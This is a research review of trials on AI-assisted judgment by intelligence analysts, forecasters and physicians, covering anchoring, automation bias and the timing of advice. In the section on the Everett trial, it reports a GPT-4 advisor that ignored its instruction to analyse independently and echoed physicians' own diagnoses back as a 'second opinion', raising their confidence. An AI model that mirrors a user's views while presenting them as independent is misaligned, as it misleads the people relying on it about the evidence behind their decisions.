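Before chatbots, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) had tried giving forecasters statistical models. In its Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a system called SAGE combined people's forecasts of geopolitical events with machine forecasts, such as projections of a data series from its past values. Benjamin and colleagues reported in 2023 that SAGE beat a human-only baseline, and Schoenegger and colleagues cite it as the main precedent for their trial. Because this result is for the whole system, it doesn't show on its own how much of the gain came from people judging better and how much from adding good machine forecasts to the average.

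IARPA's next attempt, REASON, is aimed at analysts' reasoning. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) traces the idea to "Curveball", the source who fabricated nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities. Analysts discounted or ignored the evidence against him. With REASON, the analyst still writes the report, and the system is supposed to read the draft, point out relevant evidence the analyst missed, including contrary evidence, and comment on weak reasoning. IARPA's *REASON* compares it to an automated grammar checker.

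Separate teams build the systems, and an independent team evaluates them. Each round of testing has about 25 problems, each consisting of a draft report and an analytic question. In answers to applicants' questions, IARPA says the systems will search at least 25 years of output from at least 20 major news outlets and return an ordered list of up to eight pieces of evidence. The software must be self-contained, so it can't use ChatGPT or any other outside model. The evaluators will also retrain the systems on classified documents. Each phase ends with a "final exam" that people take individually.

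The evaluators must distinguish good reasoning from reasoning that merely reads well, which is hard with fluent language models. The distinction matters because IARPA's target is the quality of argument in a report. REASON could therefore improve analysts' handling of evidence without making their judgments more accurate, as Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) did in the British trial. One applicant doubted that the final exam would have enough participants to detect a difference from the control group, and IARPA left the details to a later plan.

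IARPA expected the program to take nearly four years and warned that success wasn't guaranteed. Its public pages give no results. Results would also help answer the question of uniformity, because the tool could make analysts' judgments more or less alike. It might lead every analyst to the same eight articles, or show each one the contrary evidence that their own draft left out.

### The deepCOM experiment

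The best evidence on AI and military analysis comes from a small German trial. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 soldiers on a master's course in intelligence and security to work with or without AI. One was excluded because of technical problems, leaving 14 with AI and 15 without. The soldiers were 20 to 33 years old and not yet experienced analysts.

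All participants had 30 minutes and the same 50 news articles about the poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. All the articles contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", but only about a third were directly useful. The AI tool, deepCOM, answered questions in full sentences with references, summarised articles, and highlighted names, places and dates. The control group had a keyword search. Participants first answered factual and analytical questions, then rated how likely various claims were on NATO's five-point scale, from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely".

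There was no official answer sheet, so the researchers used the answers of seven military intelligence experts, who had been soldiers for 21.5 years on average. The experts worked without AI, had no time limit, and took nearly four hours. On the first part, soldiers with AI scored 18.2 points on average and those without it 11.5, a gap of about one standard deviation. On the second part, the probability ratings of soldiers with AI were closer to the experts'. For example, almost all the experts thought it "highly unlikely" that the gas was something other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of the two. Most of the soldiers with AI agreed, while those without it tended to say "unlikely".

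The large gain in the first part came mostly from questions with short factual answers, such as who controlled the town. On questions that called for an argument, the difference could have been due to chance. Both groups did worse on later items because they were running out of time, so the score partly measures how fast people could find information. The gap in probability ratings was modest and only just significant (p = .047).

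The trial scored agreement with experts, not accuracy. Agreement is a reasonable benchmark for facts stated in the articles but a weaker one for the probability ratings, because a tool that pulled everyone toward the experts' view would raise scores even where the experts were wrong. They could have been wrong, because the facts of the attack were disputed. Western governments blamed the Syrian air force, while Syria, Russia and Iran said that bombs had hit a rebel store of poison gas.

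On one worry the result is encouraging. Soldiers with AI were no more confident in their judgments than the others, although they did better. Nitzl and colleagues also suggest that AI saves time, partly because its users needed 30 minutes and the experts almost four hours. But the control group had 30 minutes too, and the experts were setting the standard, so this comparison shows very little. (One of the researchers works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company.)

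Other studies provide even less evidence. In *SmartBook* (2023), ten military personnel with one to ten years' experience of writing intelligence reports rated situation reports drafted by an AI system, for instance on whether the questions used as headings were strategically important. These ratings measure users' opinions of the drafts, and an analyst can like a draft that leads to a wrong conclusion. Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025) report what they call a preliminary uplift study in *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, covering models that combine satellite images, phone locations, social media and documents. Their abstract gives no sample size, outcome measure or result.

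### AI forecasters on their own in 2026

GPT-4-Turbo was a weak forecaster by today's standards. In a 2023 tournament, its predecessor GPT-4 did not significantly beat a strategy that uses no information. Early results on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, were better but still behind the best humans. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the general public 0.121 (lower is better). The best model scored 0.136 on its own and 0.122 when it could see a crowd's forecast.

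By 20 April 2026, the gap between superforecasters and the best AI system on ForecastBench was small. The benchmark now uses a scale on which always guessing fifty-fifty scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The leaderboard reproduced in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) lists the superforecasters' median forecast at 70.9 and the best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, at 67.9.

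AI systems closed the gap with superforecasters within months. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions taken from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, which often concern one-off events, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median. AI had already matched superforecasters in May on questions generated from data series, where looking up past figures helps a lot.

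Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work to clients, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in 2024. The institute has to extrapolate from that round to compare the human scores with those of new models, and it agrees that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Results from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, don't have this problem, because people and AI systems there answer the same new questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans won.

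| Season | Bot team's score | Significant human lead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap is practically zero (p = 0.935), but its margin of error is roughly 6 points either way, so either side could be a few points ahead. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Adding more bots to a team didn't improve its score, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08, presumably because many of them were worse forecasters. How far AI models also share mistakes is a separate question.

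These live results are better evidence than tests of models on questions whose answers are already known. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains that in such tests, a model may have learned the outcome in training, or a search tool may return information from after the forecast date.

The 2023 trial's comparison of a weak assistant with a stronger one that was still a poor forecaster is therefore out of date. Schoenegger and colleagues foresaw this, citing chess, where people improved computers' play for about ten years until the computers became too strong to benefit from their help. None of the trials above tested whether people with an advisor as good as today's do better than the advisor alone.

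Parity with superforecasters also changes the argument about shared errors, because the best AI systems now seem accurate enough on questions like ForecastBench's for a whole group to copy them without losing accuracy. ForecastBench compares the systems with the median forecast of many superforecasters, which is harder to match than the forecasts of a typical superforecaster.

AI advisors may not be accurate enough on an intelligence analyst's questions. Among the leading AI entries in April, one had been given the crowd's forecast and another was labeled "crowd-adjusted", so part of their accuracy came from human forecasts. Questions about a closed regime's intentions that rely on secret reports usually have no public crowd forecast for the AI to use.

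## Trials with physicians

Medicine has much better randomized evidence on experts with AI than intelligence analysis does. A biopsy or genetic test eventually settles many diagnoses, so researchers can remove the answer from a patient's record, show the record to physicians who have never seen it, and count how many get it right. They can reuse the record with any number of physicians, and each physician can work through several records in an hour. Physicians also have licenses and formal levels of training, which makes it easier to compare novices with specialists. The first trial below had fifty participants, as did the British trial of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), but the physicians completed 244 cases based on real patients, while the ACH trial used one fictional case.

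### GPT-4 as a diagnostic aid

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 trial in which a random half of 50 American physicians had access to GPT-4. All of them could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. They had an hour for up to six cases. The cases were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have learned them in training.

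For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. The form resembles an ACH matrix, except that supporting evidence also counts. Graders scored the whole form, not just the final diagnosis, without knowing which group the physician was in.

Physicians' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. The estimated gain was 2 points (95 percent confidence interval −4 to 8), so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one remains possible. GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92 percent.

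Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians got so little from a model that did so well because they didn't know how to prompt it. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds, whereas 29 of the 50 physicians used language models less than once a month or had never used one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review, lists other proposed explanations, such as physicians dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, and notes that the trial tested none of them. The scoring may also have favoured the model, because physicians got no points for findings they left out and spent only about nine minutes on each case.

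### Treatment decisions

Treatment decisions often have no single right answer. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) gives the example of a two-centimetre nodule that doctors find by chance in a patient's lung. An immediate biopsy may be best for a patient who is unlikely to come back, a scan for one who is reluctant to have an invasive procedure, and repeated imaging for one who doesn't have long to live.

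In one trial, 92 physicians worked through five cases, receiving the information in stages, and were scored against rubrics written by experts. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0 percent and those without it averaged 35.7 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gain was 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7 percent, about the same as the physicians who used it.

The rubrics gave credit for good answers and did not penalize bad ones, so writing more tended to raise the score. When the researchers adjusted for length, the gain fell to 3.7 points. Physicians with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case, but the gain was still 5.4 points after adjusting for time. The researchers found little difference in potential harm. They judged 12.7 percent of answers with GPT-4 and 14.3 percent of those without it to have a medium or high likelihood of harming the patient.

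The difference between the trials' results does not establish that GPT-4 helps with treatment but not with diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026), another review, cautions that the tasks, the information available, the scoring and the way physicians used the model could all explain the difference. The trials may not disagree, since a gain of 5 points is within both confidence intervals.

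### Rare diseases and confident mistakes

The largest gain came in diagnosing rare diseases, which physicians know little about. For *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited physicians from 28 hospitals and gave each five rare-disease cases from their own department. The physicians, in two groups, first diagnosed the cases unaided, and each group got only about one in eight right. Then one group searched the internet, while the other could also use RaDaR, a language model trained on rare diseases. Accuracy rose to 28.0 percent with internet search alone and 49.4 percent with RaDaR as well, a gap of 21.4 points (11.2 to 31.7). The groups spent about the same time per case.

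Of the 84 physicians, 76 finished the trial, 40 in the internet group and 36 in the RaDaR group. The researchers excluded the other eight from the analysis. This could bias the comparison if physicians who struggled were more likely to quit, but eight is too few to explain such a large gap.

This is also one of the few trials that recorded physicians' confidence, which they rated from 1 to 5 after each case. The researchers rescaled the ratings to 0–1 and measured how far each one was from the result, scored as 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. The average gap was 0.48 with RaDaR and 0.39 without it, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the AI had worsened calibration.

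That conclusion doesn't follow, because the measure rises as accuracy approaches 50 percent, even for people who know exactly how accurate they are. A physician who is right 28 percent of the time and always states 28 percent confidence has an average gap of 2 × 0.28 × 0.72 = 0.40. One who is right 49 percent of the time and always states 49 percent confidence has a gap of 0.50. The two groups' actual gaps were slightly smaller than these.

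More worrying, physicians with RaDaR were more often confident when they were wrong. They gave a confidence rating of 4 or 5 to 66 percent of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27 percent for the internet group. That was 60 confident mistakes in 180 cases with RaDaR and 39 in 200 without it. Physicians with RaDaR also made more correct diagnoses, 89 compared with 56, and both groups were similarly confident when they were right. A confident diagnosis was therefore about as likely to be right in either group. But RaDaR made physicians confident much more often, and a physician who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis has less reason to order another test.

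### How the AI presents its advice

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the form of the advice matters. In the study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and a scan. One group had no AI. The others received GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

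| Form of advice | Gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% |
| List of five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% for its first choice, 80% for the whole list |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% |

When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw a list gave it as their own diagnosis in 63 to 80 percent of cases, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. With the other two formats, they did so in 25 to 31 percent of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing five named options makes people less likely to think of a sixth. An analyst who asks an AI advisor for a list of hypotheses could likewise overlook ones that aren't on it.

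Step-by-step reasoning helped partly because GPT-4 was more accurate when it had to reason first. In cases where the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, reasoning had no advantage over the list. Radiologists were right in 94 percent of those cases with reasoning, 96 percent with the list, 90 percent with the diagnosis only and 78 percent without AI. The researchers argue that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format made the most difference, and reasoning still had an advantage when they adjusted statistically for the model's errors.

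### A copilot in the consulting room

In all these trials the physicians read a case that somebody else had already written up, whereas in practice physicians also have to decide what to ask. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial in which 13 Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, an AI system listened in and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, the physicians had no outside help, not even the reference works they would normally use.

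Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. The right one was among them in 74.6 percent of consultations with the copilot and 62.3 percent without it, a gain of 12.3 points (2.7 to 22.6). The first diagnosis was right 9 points more often with the copilot, but that difference could have been due to chance. Consultations with the copilot took about 35 seconds longer. One of the three authors works for Medsys AI, which makes the copilot.

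The researchers also ran the copilot silently during the consultations without AI to see how often physicians made the same mistakes on their own. When the copilot's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it submitted a matching first diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent), compared with 19 of 47 (40 percent) for physicians who didn't see it. The difference could be chance (p = .09). But since physicians often made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion, those who agree with a wrong AI have not necessarily followed it, and studies that count every match as overreliance exaggerate the problem. The copilot would also often have been a poor check on these physicians, because it was wrong in the same way.

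### Who gains

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest support for the common claim that AI advice helps novices most. At one Chinese hospital, 28 physicians each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases, first alone, then after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, and then after reading its reasoning. They were in four groups of seven, ranging from recent residency graduates to consultant blood specialists. After seeing the suggestions, the two groups without specialist training in blood diseases improved significantly, the two specialist groups did not, and the four groups no longer differed significantly. Reading the model's reasoning led to no detectable further improvement.

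The gains disappeared when the model's ten suggestions didn't include the right disease, which Yu and colleagues call "biased" output. The odds that a physician failed to improve were then about 46 times higher, although the confidence interval runs from 6 to nearly 6,000. Some of this increase was inevitable, because a list without the right disease can't help anyone find it. The figure also combines physicians who stayed the same with those who got worse, so it doesn't show how many gave up a correct answer. The study had no control group, and some physicians might have improved just by taking a second look.

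Other studies don't show that experience reduces the benefit. Chen and colleagues found that RaDaR's benefit did not differ significantly between more and less experienced physicians. In the radiology trial, subspecialists gained 13 points from step-by-step reasoning on cases in their own field. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) reports similar gains for mid-career and senior orthopedic physicians who saw advice from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 27 mid-career physicians improved from 42 to 69 percent, and the 15 senior ones from 59 to 83 percent.

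How much the AI helps probably depends on how much a physician knows about the disease at hand, which is not the same as seniority. Blood specialists regularly see rare blood diseases, so they had little to gain. The senior orthopedic physicians still missed four in ten of their cases, so the AI could help them more.

Cusacovich and colleagues report that the copilot raised accuracy by 35 points among the physicians who did worst without it and made no clear difference among the best. It raised accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 on the easiest. These figures are probably exaggerated, because the researchers used the same consultations without AI both to identify the weak physicians and hard cases and to measure the effect of AI. Each physician had only about nine consultations without AI, so chance alone could easily move a score by 16 points. A physician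 who was unlucky in those consultations would look weak and then seem to improve with AI. In their own model, the researchers detected no real differences in ability between the physicians, and they treat the result as a hypothesis to test.

### Physicians with AI compared with AI alone

| Trial | Gain from AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | AI alone compared with assisted physicians |
|---|---|---|
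| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 2 (−4 to 8) | AI well ahead (92% to 76%) |
| Goh and colleagues, patient care | 6.5 (2.7 to 10.2) | About equal |
| Chen and colleagues | 21.4 (11.2 to 31.7) | Not compared on the same cases |
| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | AI ahead |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 12.3 (2.7 to 22.6) | No significant difference |

AI usually helped the physicians, but the assisted physicians did not clearly beat the AI in any of these trials, or in *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial by Everett and colleagues on whether advice should come first or second. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports a counterexample, a randomized trial in which students with a language model were more accurate than both unaided students and the model alone.

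The same pattern holds beyond medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than the better of people alone and AI alone in each experiment. The second comparison is slightly biased against people with AI, because the better of two scores is partly due to luck.

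When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone did better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people sorting pictures of birds were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when they shouldn't.

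Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. A later synthesis by the same team covers only generative AI, such as chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so a random person with AI would outscore a random person without it about 65 percent of the time. But people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

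The first figure may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which suggests that small studies with weak results may have gone unpublished. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, since few researchers measured how the AI performed alone. The team also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of studies found that AI helps people and that people usually don't improve on an AI that outperforms them. The second finding matters more as models improve, and the physician trials used models that are now well behind the best.

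The two syntheses differ on whether AI explanations help. In the 2024 synthesis, showing people the AI's explanation made no significant difference. In the 2026 one, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation, which fits the radiology trial. But the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways.

### From diagnosis to open-ended analysis

The experiments on structured techniques did not settle whether helping analysts think of hypotheses makes them more accurate, but in medicine this kind of help does seem to improve accuracy. In Yu and colleagues' study, a bare list of disease names produced nearly all the improvement, probably because a physician who has forgotten a disease, or never encountered it, can often recognise that it fits the case once somebody names it.

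An intelligence analyst might gain in the same way from a hypothesis that nobody in the office had considered. But a model can learn from a catalogue of rare diseases, and new patients tend to resemble old ones, whereas no catalogue exists of a foreign leader's possible intentions. Governments also try to deceive foreign analysts, while patients rarely fake symptoms to mislead their doctors. In most of the trials, physicians had already gathered and summarised the evidence, which is much of an analyst's job.

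The treatment trial most closely resembles open-ended analysis, but it has the weakest measure of success because its rubrics measure agreement with a panel of experts. The German trial of military analysis has the same weakness. A similar problem arises with second opinions in ordinary medicine. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin et al., 2026) cites studies in which a second physician often changed the treatment, but it was not always possible to establish which physician was right.

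Late or missing answers also make it harder to learn when to trust the advice, an ability that Vaccaro and colleagues credit to people who are good at a task. A radiologist who overrules the AI may see the biopsy result within days, but an analyst who overrules it on why a government changed course may never find out whether that was right.

Intelligence agencies could still copy the medical design. Goh and colleagues used unpublished patient records because they needed cases with known answers that no model had seen in training. Their archives presumably contain old questions that later evidence settled but whose answers never became public. Analysts new to those questions could work through several in a day, with or without an AI advisor.

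## Anchoring on advice, and when advice should arrive

Physicians with an AI advisor usually did better than those without one but rarely better than the AI alone, so some must have rejected good advice. Others accepted bad advice. Preventing both mistakes requires knowing why people shift their judgments toward advice and whether it matters if the person or the AI gives an opinion first.

### Three reasons to move toward advice

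Take again the analyst whose estimate for the Abbottabad compound moves from 40 to 65 percent after an AI advisor gives 80.

An analyst who moves toward an AI advisor's estimate may be updating rationally. If the advisor has a good record, its estimate is evidence, and ignoring it would waste information.

The analyst may instead be anchoring on the number, however little it is worth. Researchers can look for this by showing one group the 80 percent before the file and another group the same figure afterwards. Both groups end up with the same information, so any difference in their final estimates must come from the order. People can also anchor on their own first estimate and move too little from it.

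Or it may be automation bias, if the analyst had contrary evidence and disregarded it because of the machine's figure.

In all three cases the analyst writes down 65 percent.

### Weight of advice

Psychologists who study advice measure how far a person moves toward it:

weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) / (advice − initial judgment)

For this analyst, the weight is (65 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.625. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it unchanged.

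A high weight on advice does not prove bias, because the best weight depends on how accurate the advisor is. If the analyst's and advisor's errors are uncorrelated and average zero, the best weight is the analyst's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. The table uses an analyst error variance of 100.

| Advisor's error variance | Best weight | A weight of 0.625 is |
|---|---|---|
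| 25 (much more accurate) | 0.80 | too low |
| 100 (equally accurate) | 0.50 | a little too high |
| 200 (less accurate) | 0.33 | far too high |

If the much more accurate advisor tends to make the same mistakes as the analyst, the best weight on its advice is even higher. When the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best weight is exactly 1, because the analyst's estimate adds nothing useful to the advisor's.

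The best weight can exceed 1. Suppose an analyst and an advisor both start from even odds and study entirely separate evidence. The analyst arrives at 70 percent (odds of 7 to 3) and the advisor at 80 percent (4 to 1). Combining the evidence means multiplying the odds, which gives 28 to 3, or about 90 percent. The analyst should therefore move past the advisor's estimate, with a weight of about (90 − 70) / (80 − 70) = 2.

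Weight of advice can't be calculated for many diagnoses, because there is nothing halfway between pneumonia and heart failure. Researchers instead compare how often people are right when the advice is right, when it is wrong, and when they get no advice.

### Experiments that plant wrong advice

Automation bias is easiest to see when the advice is wrong, so several teams have deliberately included mistakes in it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast scans. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

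| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong.

The experiment doesn't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because nobody rated the mammograms without suggestions. The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If they would have been right 70 percent of the time on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 50 points, but only by 30 if they would have been right half the time. The critical review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times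 in 40, and that the ratings affected no patients.

*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a University of Nottingham study in which ten readers looked at 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool had missed, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71 percent to 39 percent. So an AI advisor can mislead people when it fails to flag a problem.

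But readers also did better on normal scans that the tool had wrongly flagged, clearing 39 percent of them instead of 21 percent. Both changes would follow if readers had become less willing to call women back in the second round. The AI may have caused that by reassuring them, but everyone read without AI first, so seeing the scans again might also have caused it.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment. As The Hospitalist describes it, 457 American hospital clinicians each viewed nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. All of them saw AI predictions, and 226 also saw explanations. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary, accuracy rose 4.4 points with a standard model and its explanations, and fell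 11.3 points with a systematically biased model. Both changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy without AI, so the drop is a clear measure of harm. On these figures, a model that otherwise worked normally would do more harm than good overall if it was biased for more than about 28 percent of patients.

The visual explanations did not remove the harm from the biased model. Explanations can also make people agree with an AI without good reason. Bokov and colleagues cite a study in which written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

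The experiments by Dratsch and Jabbour predate chatbots like ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. Dratsch and colleagues submitted their paper two months earlier, and Jabbour and colleagues began their survey in April 2022. A chatbot's fluent arguments might make its mistakes more persuasive, but users can also question it, which might make the mistakes easier to expose.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested the effect of faulty chatbot advice on 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

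Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those given advice that contained errors scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group named the right leading diagnosis in 90.5 percent of cases, and the second in 76.1 percent.

The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three cases with errors, the loss averaged about 28 points on those. It was probably larger among physicians who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 percent consulted ChatGPT. Like the mammography experiment, this trial had no group that worked without AI, so it shows that faulty advice is worse than good advice but not that it is worse than none. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the damage without preventing it.

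People may defer in this way to any advisor they respect, not only to machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount whichever source was named.

### The AI as first or second opinion

If people anchor on advice, forming their own judgment before they see it might help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the order of judgment and advice with 70 American physicians, almost all in internal medicine. They reused the six unpublished cases and the scoring from the trial in which GPT-4 had barely helped physicians diagnose, but this time they gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to act as a diagnostic partner.

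In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted each case into the system and read its diagnoses and proposed next steps before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered alone, though they could use Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted in the case and their answers. The system was supposed to analyse the case independently, then show a table of where it agreed and disagreed with the physician, with a critique of each diagnosis. The physicians could ask questions before keeping or revising their answers.

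| | Mean score | Gain over unaided answers, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' unaided answers | 75% | |
| AI second | 82% | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first | 85% | 9.9 (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% | |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance (−1.7 to 7.6). The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so either order could still have a smaller advantage. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that matter most to a patient. This was one of several secondary comparisons and needs replication.

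The unaided score comes from the AI-second group's first answers, so that group's gain includes any improvement from simply looking at the case again. The AI-first group's gain is measured against different people's scores. Reading the AI's analysis helped more often than it hurt. In the AI-second group, the score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8 percent).

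The trial doesn't show whether an initial judgment protects against anchoring. The AI was better than the physicians, so a physician who anchored heavily on it would usually score higher. An AI-first advantage would appear whether physicians were using good advice sensibly or copying it without thinking. To tell these apart, the researchers would have had to plant errors, as Qazi and colleagues did.

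The experiment with trainee teachers did include misleading recommendations, and judging before seeing the advice protected participants almost completely. This is the most direct evidence that judging first works, though the participants were not physicians.

### When the AI anchors on the physician

A physician who answers first can influence the AI. According to the preprint *From Tool to Teammate*, the AI in Everett and colleagues' trial had instructions to do its own analysis "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input", but the person running the sessions noticed that it did not seem to comply.

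The researchers then compared the AI's output with the physicians' unaided answers in 58 cases, half from each group. In the AI-first group, where the AI had not seen any physician's opinion, its list included all three of a physician's diagnoses in 3 percent of cases. In the AI-second group, where it had seen the physician's opinion, it did so in 48 percent. The AI's next steps overlapped completely with the physician's in 24 percent of AI-first cases and 52 percent of AI-second cases.

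This was a small check that the researchers had not planned in advance, but 3 against 48 percent is too large a gap to put down to chance. The AI's "second opinion" therefore partly repeated the physician's own. The AI listed five diagnoses, so when it repeated the physician's three, only two places remained for anything new. If those three were wrong, the physician might have taken their appearance in the AI's list as confirmation. In the AI-second group, 97 percent of physicians agreed that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses, and some of that confidence may have come from seeing their own ideas repeated.

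Software can easily fix this problem without relying on the model to follow instructions. It can send the model only the case, save its answer, and then send the physician's answer for comparison. An intelligence agency could likewise have its AI coworkers assess the evidence before they see the analyst's draft.

### Arguments for both answers

Another way to reduce the influence of advice is to show people the case against it. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) had a similar purpose, but the experiments on it found little effect on confirmation bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a version of this for AI advice with 192 members of the public. Each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The topics were meant to be hard for people without special training, and participants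 were right only 55 percent of the time on their own.

Participants first gave a probability for their answer. They then questioned GPT-3.5, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and gave a final probability. Before the conversation, a random half also read two arguments written by the AI, one for each answer. The researchers chose each person's four questions so that the AI's own answer was right on exactly three.

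This design gives a benchmark for rational updating. A person who knows nothing about the subject, but knows that the AI is right three times out of four, should give its answer a 75 percent chance of being correct. The average shift among people who saw no arguments would move a person from 50 percent to about 83 percent, which is too far. Among people who had read both arguments, the average shift would move a person from 50 percent to about 74 percent, almost exactly the benchmark.

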